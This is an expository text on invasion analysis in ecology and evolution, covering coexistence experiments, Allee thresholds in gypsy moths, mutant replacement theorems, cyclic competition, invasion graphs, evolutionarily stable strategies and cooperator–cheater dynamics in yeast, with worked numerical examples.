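The two-species condition still holds despite the criticism, because it only restates the invasion tests. The criticism does apply to comparisons of niche overlap across many pairs of species that treat overlap as a cause of coexistence in its own right. The pairwise formulas also do not determine the outcome once a third species is present.

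### Ten annual plants in California

Ecologists have found many differences in how neighbouring species live, but showing that these differences let the species coexist is harder. Hille Ris Lambers and Levine (2013) explain in *Niche differences and fitness differences drive competitive coexistence and exclusion* that the advantage a species gains from being rare is difficult to separate from its overall competitive strength.

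Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009), in *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, tried to separate the effects of niche differences and fitness differences by removing those of niche differences. They worked with ten annual plants that grow on serpentine, a rock that forms poor soil. UC Santa Barbara's *Scientists Demonstrate Importance of Niche Differences in Biodiversity* describes the site as rocky outcrops in the north of Santa Barbara County, where many species grow close together. The ten species differ in how deep they root and when they shed their seeds. The roots of one grass reach 50 centimetres down and those of a sage 169. In 2007, the earliest species had shed half its seeds by mid-April and the latest by late August.

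The experimenters sowed each plot with 15 grams of seed per square metre, divided equally by weight among the ten species. In the control plots, they harvested all the seeds the plants produced and estimated how many ungerminated seeds had survived in the soil. They scaled the total back to 15 grams per square metre and sowed this mixture in a fresh plot next to the old one.

In the other plots, they set the next seed mixture themselves, using calculated growth rates. They measured how well each species germinated, survived and set seed, then calculated the growth rate the species would have if every plant held back its own species and its competitors equally. In Chesson's terms, this sets the niche overlap to 1. Then a species grows no faster when rare than when common, as long as the habitat is full. They multiplied each species' seed number by this rate, scaled the mixture to 15 grams,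 and sowed it. They repeated both procedures for a second generation, with ten plots in each treatment.

The calculated growth rates differed between species by several orders of magnitude. At these rates, the sage was projected to make up 99.9 percent of the community within 15 years, or within 29 years by a second method of calculation. After two generations in the field, the Shannon diversity index, which is highest when many species have equal shares, was one third lower in the plots without niche differences than in the controls.

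Levine and HilleRisLambers also simulated ten identical species whose shares changed only by chance. The gap between the two treatments was as large as the one they had observed in fewer than 10 of 100,000 simulations. In a separate experiment, they changed the species' relative abundance and found that population growth rates rose when species became rare.

The separate experiment comes closest to an invasion test, because it measures growth at low abundance directly. The fall in diversity depends partly on the experimenters' model, which they used to choose the seed mixtures. Of the eight models they compared, it best described how seed production falls as plants become more crowded. Two generations are also too few to show that all ten species would persist indefinitely in the controls. The result is good evidence that niche differences together have a large effect, but it doesn't show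 whether root depth, timing or something else is responsible.

### Species that shrink when they are scarce

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, crowding can only lower a species' per-capita growth rate, so a species alone in a habitat has its highest rate when it is rarest. Many real species do worse when they are scarce, because individuals can't find mates or because a small group loses too large a fraction of its members to predators. Ecologists call this an *Allee effect*, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish survived better in more crowded tanks. If the effect is strong, the population shrinks when its density is below a minimum, the *Allee threshold*, and grows when it is above.

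Barabás and colleagues add such a threshold to the competition equations. Rescaled so that each species has a carrying capacity of 100, their example gives species 1 the growth rate

2 × (N1/25 − 1) × (1 − N1/100) − 0.004 × N2

and species 2 the same with the numbers exchanged. Below 25 individuals, the first bracket is negative, and the species declines even without a competitor. A rare newcomer facing 100 residents has a growth rate of about −2.4, so neither species can invade the other. A biologist who relied on the invasion test would expect only one species to survive.

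Yet the two species can coexist at about 93 each, and they return to these numbers after a moderate disturbance. If about 33 or more newcomers arrive at once among 100 residents, they multiply until the two species reach this balance. Competition between them is weak, and the newcomers' low number on arrival is the only obstacle to coexistence. The invasion test correctly shows that a few newcomers will fail, but it gives no information about a larger group.

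The gypsy moth shows how large such a threshold can be in the field. It is native to Eurasia, escaped near Boston in 1869, and has spread over more than a million square kilometres of the United States, where its caterpillars strip the leaves from forests. According to *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, females of the European form can't fly, and males find them by scent. This works poorly over long distances, so many females in a sparse colony never mate.

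The US Department of Agriculture sets out more than 100,000 scented traps each year along the edge of the gypsy moth's range. Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues (2006), in *Allee effects and pulsed invasion by the gypsy moth*, used these catches to estimate a threshold of about 17 male moths per trap. Colonies were more likely to shrink than grow below this threshold, and more likely to grow between it and about 687 moths per trap.

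The threshold varies from place to place. In *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation*, Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues (2007) divided the trapping area into 5-by-5-kilometre squares and compared each square's catch from one year to the next between 1996 and 2004. They defined the threshold as the lowest catch at which a local population had an even chance of at least replacing itself. They chose this definition because a year-to-year growth rate is very sensitive to counting errors when traps catch only one or two moths.

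The threshold was 2.2 moths per trap in Wisconsin and 20.7 in West Virginia, Virginia and North Carolina. In Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, populations were more likely to shrink than to hold their numbers at every density, so there was no threshold to measure. In all three regions the moth advanced more slowly in years when the Allee effect was stronger. The correlations ranged from −0.74 to −0.95, each based on at most eight pairs of years. Mating success depends on density in much the same way across the regions, so Tobin and colleagues could not explain the differences in the threshold.

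Johnson and colleagues found that the moth's range expands in pulses about four years apart, and they attribute the pulses to the threshold. Vehicles and cargo occasionally carry moths or their eggs far beyond the edge of the range. While the populations near the edge are small, too few moths arrive in one place, and the new colonies die out. Once those populations have grown, enough moths arrive together to pass the threshold, and the range jumps forward. In a simulation with both an Allee effect and long-distance transport, the pulses came every four years, and removing either one eliminated them. The researchers therefore suggest suppressing outbreaks just inside the edge of the range as well as destroying new colonies beyond it.

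## What follows a successful invasion

Biologists calculate an invader's growth rate in conditions that the resident alone has set. Once the invader is common, it also affects those conditions, so its growth rate changes. In the chemostat, the more efficient microbe replaced the resident. In the Lotka–Volterra model, two species that could each invade the other coexisted. An invasion can also end with the resident recovering and driving the invader out, or with both dying out. The outcome depends partly on how much the invader differs from the resident.

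### Mutants that differ only slightly

A mutant that can invade, and differs only slightly from the resident, normally replaces it. Priklopil and Lehmann (2020), in *Invasion implies substitution in ecological communities with class-structured populations*, give the intuitive argument. Nearly identical individuals affect each other almost equally, whichever type they belong to, so the population hardly changes as the mutant spreads. The mutant's advantage therefore stays almost the same too. For organisms that clone themselves and mix freely, the mutant's share p changes at the rate

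dp/dt ≈ p × (1 − p) × δ × S

Here δ is the difference between the mutant's trait and the resident's, and S is the selection gradient. Since p × (1 − p) is positive at every share p between 0 and 1, a mutant that gains share when rare keeps gaining until no residents are left.

The snails that compete weakly across different food sizes show how good the approximation is. A mutant at 0.9 in a pond of snails at 1 grows at about 0.0026 a month when it arrives. Once it has taken over, the old type declines at about 0.0021 a month, so the mutant's advantage has shrunk by a fifth. For a mutant at 0.99, the two rates are 0.000251 and 0.000247 a month.

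The argument fails where S is zero. The remaining terms in the formula are tiny, but they can change sign as the mutant's share rises, so the two types may coexist. Evolutionary branching starts at such points. *Unfolding the resident–invader dynamics of similar strategies* (Dercole and Geritz, 2016) describes competition near these points as "essentially Lotka–Volterra": one type wins, both persist, or whichever is established first stays. If one of two similar types could not return from rarity, the two can coexist only in exceptional cases.

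W. D. Hamilton called the replacement principle a "gift from God" because it lets biologists predict a long series of replacements from growth rates alone. The proof came in stages. In *Invasion dynamics and attractor inheritance* (2002), Geritz, Gyllenberg and colleagues proved what they call the Tube Theorem, that if the mutant is similar enough to the resident and starts out rare, the combined number of residents and mutants stays close to the pattern that the residents followed on their own. This rules out a collapse and most cases in which the resident recovers, because the combined number would have to move away from that pattern.

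Geritz (2005), in *Resident-invader dynamics and the coexistence of similar strategies*, proved that an invading mutant replaces the resident if the resident population is at a stable size and the selection gradient isn't zero. Dercole and Rinaldi (2008) also established this result. If several traits mutate together, the proof requires the mutation to have a clear component along the gradient. Priklopil and Lehmann extended the result to populations divided into classes by age or size, but note that nobody has settled whether it holds for every kind of structured population.

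None of these theorems gives a fixed size for a "slight" difference. The permitted difference can shrink towards zero where a small change in the trait makes the resident population jump to another pattern or disappear. The theorems are also of little use for an invader from another species, which usually differs from the resident in many ways.

### When the resident recovers

Some differences between strategies can't be small, such as whether a plant flowers in its first year or its second. In *The Resident Strikes Back*, Mylius and Diekmann (2001) studied competition between annuals and biennials in the case where annuals on their own alternate between two population sizes.

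Suppose a population of annual plants changes each year by a factor of e^(2.3 × (1 − N/1,000)), where N is the number of plants in flower. On their own, the annuals alternate between 408 and 1,592 plants, because each leaves 3.9 offspring in a sparse year and 0.26 in a crowded one. Then ten biennials arrive. They spend one year as seedlings that take up no room and flower the next, and each leaves only 90 percent as many offspring as an annual flowering in the same year. But the biennials all flower in sparse years, so their number multiplies by about 3.5 every two years, while the annuals only replace themselves.

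| Year | Annuals in flower | Biennials in flower | Annuals in flower a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 408 | 10 | 1,556 |
| 2 | 433 | 34 | 1,474 |
| 4 | 495 | 105 | 1,242 |
| 6 | 712 | 237 | 800 |
| 8 | 1,267 | 240 | 395 |
| 10 | 1,588 | 67 | 352 |
| 12 | 1,562 | 13 | 416 |
| 14 | 1,594 | 3 | 404 |

The biennials crowd the years in which they flower, and this reverses the annuals' cycle. From year 8 on, even years are the crowded ones. The biennials still flower in even years, so they decline deterministically, losing roughly three-quarters of their number every two years until they disappear.

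A much poorer biennial, leaving only 30 percent as many offspring as an annual, would persist because it would grow too slowly to disturb the rhythm. About 19 biennials would live beside 457 annuals in the sparse years. Mylius and Diekmann found the same pattern: rather inferior invaders coexist with the resident, while less inferior ones invade and are then expelled. They call a resident that expels its invaders in this way "invasible, yet invincible". After it has recovered, other mutants can invade again, which in the example would be biennials that flower in odd years.

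The resident could recover here because it had two possible patterns, and the invader pushed it from one to the other. An invader's positive growth rate on arrival holds only for the pattern the residents follow at the time. *Same Resident Strains, Different Attractors* (2026) describes a disease model in which two resident strains can either stay at constant levels or cycle. With all else equal, a particular third strain grows if the residents are constant and declines if they cycle.

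A predator can cause its own extinction in another way. *Building modern coexistence theory from the ground up* (Spaak and Schreiber, 2023) describes three competitors that coexist until a predator of two of them invades. The predator weakens its prey so much that the third competitor drives them out, and the predator then dies out because it has nothing left to eat. Here the old community doesn't return, because only the third competitor remains.

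### When both die out

An invasion that ends in the extinction of both types is called *evolutionary suicide*. Geritz discusses a model by Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen in which the population has an Allee threshold. Suppose each snail has 4.5 × N/(1 + N) young a year, where N is the number of snails in thousands, and its death rate, 1 + N, rises with crowding. Births balance deaths at 2,000 snails, and the population returns to that size after small disturbances, but it dies out if it falls below the Allee threshold of 500.

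A mutant then appears that is more aggressive and less fertile. Without competition it would have 3.9 young a year, compared with the resident's 4.5. Each resident harms it only 60 percent as much as it harms another resident, while the mutant harms each resident 40 percent more than another resident would. Among 2,000 residents, the mutant has 2.6 young a year and a death rate of 2.2, so it invades, growing at a rate of 0.4 a year.

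As the mutants spread, the population's average fertility falls. The population can hold steady only while that average is at least 4, which requires that mutants make up no more than five-sixths of the snails. Beyond that share, deaths exceed births at every density. The mutants keep gaining share as long as more than 500 snails remain in total, and below 500 neither type can recover.

A series of small mutations has the same result if each trades fertility for aggression at the same rate. Each mutant replaces its predecessor, as the theorems predict, until fertility is just above 4. The next mutant lowers fertility below 4, and the population collapses. The stable population is still about 1,000 snails when fertility reaches 4, so the change is abrupt. Geritz and colleagues found that small mutations can cause evolutionary suicide only near such an abrupt change.

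The residents' growth rate can't be used to predict this, because it is zero in any steady population. *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, a chapter on evolution and conservation, adds that a population can collapse suddenly even when adaptive evolution has been improving its viability.

### Three species that exclude one another in turn

For two Lotka–Volterra competitors, mutual invasibility guarantees coexistence. For larger communities, MacArthur and Levins used a test that requires each species to be able to invade a community of all the others. Spaak and Schreiber call this the naive invasion criterion. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* concludes that mutual invasibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for coexistence in general.

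Robert May and Warren Leonard published a simple counterexample in 1975. Three species have the same growth rate and the same carrying capacity, say 100. Each has a competition coefficient of 0.8 against one of its rivals and 1.1 against the other, in a circle:

| Species | Coefficient for harm from species 1 | From species 2 | From species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
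| 3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1 |

A few individuals of species 1 among 100 of species 2 face the equivalent of 80 competitors and increase, while a few of species 2 among 100 of species 1 face the equivalent of 110 and decline, so species 1 excludes species 2. In the same way, species 2 excludes species 3, and species 3 excludes species 1. Because no pair coexists, the missing species has no pair to invade, and the naive criterion can't be applied. Yet all three species persist together, at about 34 individuals each.

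If the 1.1 becomes 1.5, the same species win the same pairwise contests, but the numbers of the three species no longer settle down. *Dynamics of a linearly-perturbed May-Leonard competition model* (Jaramillo, Mrad and Stepien, 2022) summarises the result. The species reach equal numbers if the two coefficients add up to less than 2. If the coefficients add up to more than 2 and one of them is below 1, the system cycles, with each species dominating in turn for longer each time.

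The growth rates explain the difference. Suppose each species would grow at a rate of 1 a month without competitors, and species 1 dominates. Species 3, the next to take over, grows at 0.2 a month, while species 2 declines at 0.1 a month if the larger coefficient is 1.1 and at 0.5 if it is 1.5. Species 2 must later make up this loss by growing at 0.2 a month when species 3 dominates.

At 1.1, each species declines half as fast as it recovers, so each low point is shallower than the last and the species move away from extinction. At 1.5, each declines two and a half times as fast as it recovers. If species 3 starts from one-hundredth of its carrying capacity, it needs about 23 months to take over. By then species 2 has fallen to about one hundred-thousandth of its carrying capacity and needs about 58 months to take over. The next species starts from about one three-trillionth. No species ever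 reaches zero in the equations, but in a real pond one soon would, leaving two species, one of which would exclude the other.

The growth rates have the same signs in both cases, so signs alone don't distinguish them. Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989) made this point about three-species systems using the May–Leonard model.

Jaramillo and colleagues added mutation, so that each species occasionally produces members of the other two. In their simulations, even a small mutation rate stopped the cycles from getting longer and longer, and the species' abundances either settled to constant levels or repeated a regular cycle. Mutation keeps adding new individuals to the rare species, which prevents it from declining indefinitely.

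Cyclic competition seems to be rare in nature. Jaramillo and colleagues cite as examples the mating strategies of side-blotched lizards and three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, which Benjamin Kerr and colleagues studied in 2002. One strain makes a toxin, the second is sensitive to it, and the third is resistant. The toxin maker kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the toxin maker, because both resistance and toxin production slow growth. On an undisturbed surface, where bacteria compete only with their neighbours, all three strains persisted. In well-mixed flasks, only the resistant strain survived. The May–Leonard equations assume complete mixing, so they don't describe the undisturbed surface, where a strain can lose ground in one place while gaining in another.

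### Invasion graphs

In *Permanence via invasion graphs*, Josef Hofbauer and Sebastian Schreiber worked out when the signs of invasion growth rates are enough to determine whether species coexist. They first list every *subcommunity*, meaning every set of species that can persist together without the rest, including the empty habitat. For each one, they calculate whether each missing species could invade. They then build an *invasion graph* by drawing an arrow from one subcommunity to another if every species gained can invade the first and no species lost can invade the second.

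If no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, the signs determine whether all the species coexist. They do if every subcommunity has at least one missing species that can invade it. Coexistence here means *permanence*, which requires that whenever all the species are present at the start, each eventually stays above a minimum that doesn't depend on their starting numbers.

Suppose three snail species each have a carrying capacity of 100. Species 1 and 3 eat different foods and don't compete. Species 1 and 2 affect each other with a competition coefficient of 0.6. Species 2 affects species 3 with a coefficient of 1.2, while species 3 affects species 2 with a coefficient of only 0.3. A missing species can invade if the number of competitors present, weighted by their effects on it, is less than 100.

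| Species present | Numbers | Competitors a missing species faces | Arrows for single arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | To 1, 2 or 3 alone |
| 1 | 100 | Species 2: 60; species 3: 0 | To 1 and 2; to 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 100 | Species 1: 60; species 3: 120 | To 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 100 | Species 1: 0; species 2: 30 | To 1 and 3; to 2 alone |
| 1 and 2 | 62.5 each | Species 3: 75 | To all three |
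| 1 and 3 | 100 each | Species 2: 90 | To all three |

Species 2 and 3 can't persist as a pair, so the naive criterion has no resident community in which to test species 1. The invasion graph still shows that all three species coexist, at abundances of about 79, 36 and 57, because it has no cycles and at least one missing species can invade each subcommunity. Species 3 survives only because species 1 suppresses species 2.

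Hofbauer and Schreiber also show that three of these tests are enough. Each species needs to be tested only against the subcommunities that lack it and that no other missing species can invade. Species 3 must be able to invade the community of species 1 and 2, species 2 must be able to invade the community of species 1 and 3, and species 1 must be able to invade species 2 alone.

In the May–Leonard model, the arrows run from species 1 to species 3, then to species 2 and back to species 1, and the theorem doesn't apply to such a loop. Species can also coexist without permanence. The two species with Allee thresholds coexisted at about 93 each, but both die out if both become scarce. The graph describes how a community assembles only if newcomers arrive in small numbers, from a fixed pool of species, with enough time between arrivals for the community to settle.

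Spaak and Schreiber applied the method to a Lotka–Volterra model that other researchers had fitted to six competing plants. In pairs, species 4 excludes species 6, species 6 excludes species 5, and both 4 and 5 exclude species 3. The graph leads to a single end point at which only species 3 is missing, although the pairwise results alone might suggest that 5 and 6 would be lost too. Species 5 can't invade a community of species 1, 2 and 6, but it can once species 4 has joined them. This prediction is only as good as the fitted model's estimated coefficients. The computation also grows quickly with the number of species, and ten species can require up to 5,120 growth rates.

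### How much an invader changes a community

An invader can join a community without displacing any residents, or it can drive out several. *Understanding the invader-driven replicator dynamics* (2025) analyses a model in which the outcome depends on one number for each species. An invader gets in if its number exceeds the residents' mean invasion fitness. If the invasion drives any species extinct, those with the lowest numbers disappear first. An invader above that threshold can join the residents even if its number is lower than all of theirs.

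Most communities can't be ranked on one scale. In *Invasions of ecological communities*, Arnoldi, Barbier and colleagues (2021) propose looking at how the invader's growth rate changes as the invader becomes more common. They argue that this density dependence, properly defined, predicts the long-term effect on the community, while the growth rate on arrival can't.

In the example of the three snail species, species 3 faces 75 competitors when it enters the community of species 1 and 2, and it has room for 100. If the residents' numbers stayed fixed, it would stop growing at 25. But each newcomer also reduces species 2, which relieves species 3 of some competition. As a result, each newcomer lowers its own species' growth rate only 44 percent as much as it would if the residents' numbers were fixed, and species 3 reaches 57. Species 2 falls from 62.5 to 36, and species 1, which now has less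 competition, rises to 79.

An invader whose growth slows only weakly as it spreads is displacing its competitors. Arnoldi and colleagues stress that this density dependence is as much a property of the invaded community as of the invader. If displacing competitors helped the invader more than its own crowding slowed it, its growth would speed up as it spread, and its population would not level off until at least one resident had disappeared.

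## Evolutionarily stable strategies

In many snake species, males wrestle for mates without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks hold back when a rival turns away and exposes its unprotected side. Biologists used to explain this restraint by its benefit to the species, which would lose many members if every quarrel were a fight to the death. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) instead looked for a benefit to the individual. They asked which way of fighting would be an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), meaning that no rare mutant that fought differently could invade.

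Game theorists describe competition with payoffs, one for each pair of strategies that can meet, much as ecologists use competition coefficients.

### The two-part test

Suppose that individuals meet in random pairs and that each meeting changes their growth rate by some payoff. E(R, M) is the payoff to an individual with the resident's strategy, R, that meets one with the mutant's strategy, M. The other payoffs, E(R, R), E(M, R) and E(M, M), follow the same pattern, with the individual's own strategy first. If mutants make up a share p of the population, everyone meets a mutant with probability p and a resident with probability 1 − p. The residents' average payoff therefore exceeds the mutants' by

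(1 − p) × [E(R, R) − E(M, R)] + p × [E(R, M) − E(M, M)]

This is a difference between two growth rates, so the mutants lose share whenever it is positive. If one individual in a thousand is a mutant, the first bracket has 999 times the weight of the second. A mutant that does worse against residents than they do against each other will decline, and one that does better will spread, almost regardless of what happens when mutants meet. If the two do equally well, the first bracket is zero and the second decides. R is therefore evolutionarily stable if, for every mutant M, either

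E(R, R) > E(M, R)

or

E(R, R) = E(M, R) and E(R, M) > E(M, M)

The mutant has negative invasion fitness under the first condition and zero invasion fitness under the second, where selection acts only through meetings with mutants. Maynard Smith and Price included the second condition because a mutant with zero invasion fitness can by chance become common enough that mutants often meet each other.

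They tried out the idea on a computer with five ways of fighting. Mouse never fights dangerously and flees if attacked. Hawk always fights dangerously until it is injured or its rival flees. Bully attacks but backs down from a rival that keeps fighting back. Retaliator fights harmlessly unless attacked, and Prober-Retaliator does the same but occasionally tries a dangerous attack, which it continues if the rival doesn't respond. A win was worth 60 points and a serious injury cost 100, with smaller amounts for scratches and for time saved. The average payoffs over 2,000 simulated contests of each kind were:

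| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-Retaliator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

Each row lists the five strategies' payoffs in a population where almost everyone uses the strategy in the first column. Among Hawks, Mouse and Bully both do better than Hawk, so Hawk isn't an ESS. Among Retaliators, no strategy does better than Retaliator. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that limited fighting benefits individual animals, provided that they respond to a dangerous attack with one of their own.

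Retaliator does not quite meet Maynard Smith and Price's own definition, though. Mouse and Retaliator both earn 29 against Retaliator and 29 against Mouse, so neither condition gives Retaliator an advantage, and Mouse's share of the population can drift. They calculated that if Mice exceed 7 percent of the population, Prober-Retaliators replace Retaliators, because Prober-Retaliators earn 27.7 more points than Retaliators against Mice and only 2.1 fewer against Retaliators.

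### Hawks and doves

The hawk–dove game reduces such contests to two strategies. Suppose two animals compete for a prize that adds 4 to fitness, and an injury subtracts 10. Two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win the prize or be injured, so each hawk's fitness changes by (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes the prize, and the dove gets nothing. Two doves share the prize and gain 2 each.

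A rare hawk among doves earns 4 while the doves earn 2, so hawks invade. A rare dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −3, so doves invade too. If the share of hawks is h, a hawk earns 4 − 7h and a dove earns 2 − 2h. These are equal when h is 0.4, so the stable mix has 40 percent hawks. Everyone then earns 1.2, less than the 2 they would earn in a population of doves.

In economics, a mixed strategy is one player's plan to choose between actions at random, with set probabilities. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) recounts that Maynard Smith reinterpreted these probabilities as shares of a population. A 40 percent chance of fighting as a hawk can therefore mean that four animals in ten always fight as hawks, or that every animal fights as a hawk 40 percent of the time.

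In a population where every animal mixes in this way, mutants and residents both earn 1.2 against residents, so stability depends on the second part of the test. Against a mutant that fights as a hawk with probability q, a resident earns 5 × (0.4 − q)² more than another mutant would. This is positive for every q except 0.4, so the mixed strategy is an ESS. However, selection against a rare mutant is very weak, because residents gain this advantage only when they meet mutants. If 1 percent of the population always plays dove, residents earn on average 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 more than the doves, and in a small population chance could easily outweigh this difference.

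Maynard Smith and Price also analysed contests in which nobody gets hurt and the animal that persists longer wins. If all residents give up after the same time, a mutant that waits slightly longer beats them. If they wait so long that they lose more by waiting than the prize is worth, a mutant that leaves at once does better. Only a random waiting time is stable. If the prize is worth 4 and each minute of waiting reduces an animal's payoff by 1, the stable waiting times average four minutes, and an animal that has already waited ten minutes is as likely to leave in the next minute as one that has just arrived.

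### The invasion barrier

In other games, newcomers do better when they are common. Suppose animals hunt in pairs and earn nothing unless both go after the same prey. Two hare hunters earn 3 each, and two deer hunters earn 7 each. Hunting hare is an ESS, because a rare deer hunter among hare hunters earns nothing. Hunting deer is also an ESS.

If the share of deer hunters is p, they earn 7p and the hare hunters earn 3 × (1 − p), and the two are equal at p = 0.3. Deer hunters decline below 30 percent and take over above it. The *invasion barrier* is the largest invading share that a resident strategy can still drive back, here 30 percent for residents that hunt hare and 70 percent for residents that hunt deer. More than 428 deer hunters would have to join 1,000 hare hunters at once to replace them, even though everyone would earn more afterwards. In general,

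invasion barrier = [E(R, R) − E(M, R)] / ([E(R, R) − E(M, R)] + [E(M, M) − E(R, M)])

when both brackets are positive.

The barrier depends on the mutant. Hare hunters have a barrier of 60 percent against a mutant that hunts deer only half the time. An ESS has a *uniform* barrier if one positive share works as a barrier against all mutants. *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (2022) notes that every ESS has a uniform barrier when individuals meet in pairs, but that Igal Milchtaich found a four-player game with an ESS that has none. In such a game, for any invading share, however small, some mutant could succeed.

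### The replicator equation

The two-part test determines what happens to rare mutants. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, set out how a population changes from any starting point. Suppose the number of individuals with each strategy grows at a per-capita rate equal to their average payoff. The total population then grows at the average payoff of all its members. A strategy's share is its number divided by the total, so its share grows at the first rate minus the second. If strategy i has share x_i,

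dx_i/dt = x_i × (payoff of strategy i − average payoff in the population)

This is the *replicator equation*. With two strategies, the rate of change of p is p × (1 − p) × the difference between their payoffs, which gives the logistic curve from the pond except that the difference can now change with p. For hawks, the rate is h × (1 − h) × (2 − 5h), so their share grows below 40 percent and shrinks above it.

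The equation can also describe a population in which nobody is born or dies. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, derive it for individuals who occasionally compare their payoff with that of another individual chosen at random. If the other earns more, they copy its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Under some other imitation rules, a strategy can survive even if a mixture of the others always earns more.

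### Nash equilibria and stable populations

In economics, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing alone. Within one population, a strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no other strategy earns more against it than it earns against itself. The equilibrium is strict if every other strategy earns less. A *rest point* of the replicator equation is a set of shares that no longer changes, and it is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. The table shows how these ideas relate to one another and to the ESS:

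| Statement that holds | Case in which the reverse fails |
|---|---|
| Every strict Nash equilibrium is an ESS | In the hawk–dove game, the mix with 40 percent hawks is an ESS, but every strategy ties against it |
| Every ESS is a stable rest point | Equal shares in the game below are stable but not an ESS |
| Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium | With 30 percent deer hunters, everyone earns 2.1 and nobody gains by switching, but any small change in the shares grows |
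| Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point | A population of doves doesn't change while it has no hawks, but a hawk would earn more |

The second reversal is the least obvious. Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, gives an example with three strategies:

| Payoff to | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose each individual plays one of the three strategies all its life, and the strategies are equally common. Each then earns two-thirds. If A rises to 40 percent and the others fall to 30 percent each, A earns more than average and B earns less, so A spreads further at first. But A depends on meeting B, and as B becomes scarce, A's payoff drops below average. The population then spirals back to equal shares.

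Suppose instead that every resident plays A, B and C with equal probability, and a mutant that always plays A appears. Against residents, the mutant earns the same payoff as a resident does. Against an A player, residents lose 4/3 on average and another mutant loses nothing. The mutant's advantage is 4/3 times its share of the population, so it spreads slowly and takes over. In the first population, an increase in A players changes the numbers of B and C players, which stops A from spreading further. In the second, the frequencies of B and C can't change separately because every resident plays all three strategies. Always playing A is an ESS in both cases.

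Taylor and Jonker found a similar game and concluded that its population, though stable, remains vulnerable to a group whose members share their gains to keep the group's mix of strategies constant. They also showed that an ESS is sometimes unstable when generations don't overlap, because the whole population changes at once and can overshoot the rest point. With only two strategies and overlapping generations, the ESS and the stable rest point are the same.

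### The same equations in ecology

Hofbauer proved in 1981 that the replicator equation for n strategies is equivalent to a Lotka–Volterra equation for n − 1 species. To convert one into the other, we divide every strategy's share by the share of one chosen strategy. In the hawk–dove game this gives y, the number of hawks per dove. Its growth rate is

(1 − h) × (2 − 3y)

The factor 1 − h changes only the speed of the dynamics. Without it, the equation is that of a single species with a maximum growth rate of 2 and a carrying capacity of two-thirds of a hawk per dove, or 40 hawks to 60 doves. With more strategies, the species in the equivalent Lotka–Volterra model may help each other as well as compete.

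Hofbauer and Sigmund also describe a conversion that keeps the number of types the same. If competing species all have the same growth rate r, their shares follow a replicator equation in which each species is a strategy and the harm it suffers counts as negative payoffs. The two species that settled at about 43 and 61 individuals play a game with a stable mix of 42 and 58 percent. Mutual invasibility corresponds to the hawk–dove game, and a priority effect to the hunting game. The three species that excluded each other in a circle play rock–scissors–paper.

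Theorems about one kind of model therefore apply to the other. For example, if two such species can each invade the other, neither is an ESS on its own. But the replicator equation omits total numbers, so we can't tell from a game whether the whole population is growing or dying out. Lotka–Volterra models in which r differs between species can also behave in more complicated ways than a game with one strategy per species.

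### Cheating yeast

Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, tested whether two strategies could each invade the other in a real population. Baker's yeast feeds on sucrose by making invertase, an enzyme that splits the sugar just outside the cell membrane. About 99 percent of the resulting glucose and fructose drifts away before the cell can absorb it, and other cells can use it. They mixed these cooperators with "cheaters", a mutant strain that makes no invertase and so avoids the burden of producing it.

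Cheaters spread when rare among cooperators. Over a wide range of conditions, cooperators also spread when rare among cheaters, and the two strains persisted together even though the cultures were well stirred. The researchers could shift the result by changing the cost of cooperation or the amount of glucose in the medium. They compared the experiment to the snowdrift game, which *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* places in the same class as hawk–dove. In this game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each does better to stay in the car if the other shovels, but to shovel if the other doesn't, because otherwise neither gets home.

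The 1 percent of the sugar that a cooperator keeps matters because a hungry cell gains much more from a little sugar than a well-fed one does. Suppose growth is proportional to the available sugar raised to the power 0.15. A lone cooperator with 1 percent of the sugar then grows half as fast as it would with all of it, while the cheaters around it get almost no sugar. When most cells cooperate, they all have plenty of sugar, and a cheater loses almost nothing by making no enzyme. If making the enzyme lowers growth by 1 percent of the full rate, the stable mix has about 10 percent cooperators.

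Cheaters also occur outside the laboratory. *The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010) reports that they make up about a tenth of yeast strains. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) notes that cheaters and cooperators can also take up sucrose directly, so cheaters don't depend entirely on cooperators. It finds that a population can do better with some cheaters than with none, unlike in the hawk–dove game, where everyone would gain if all were doves.

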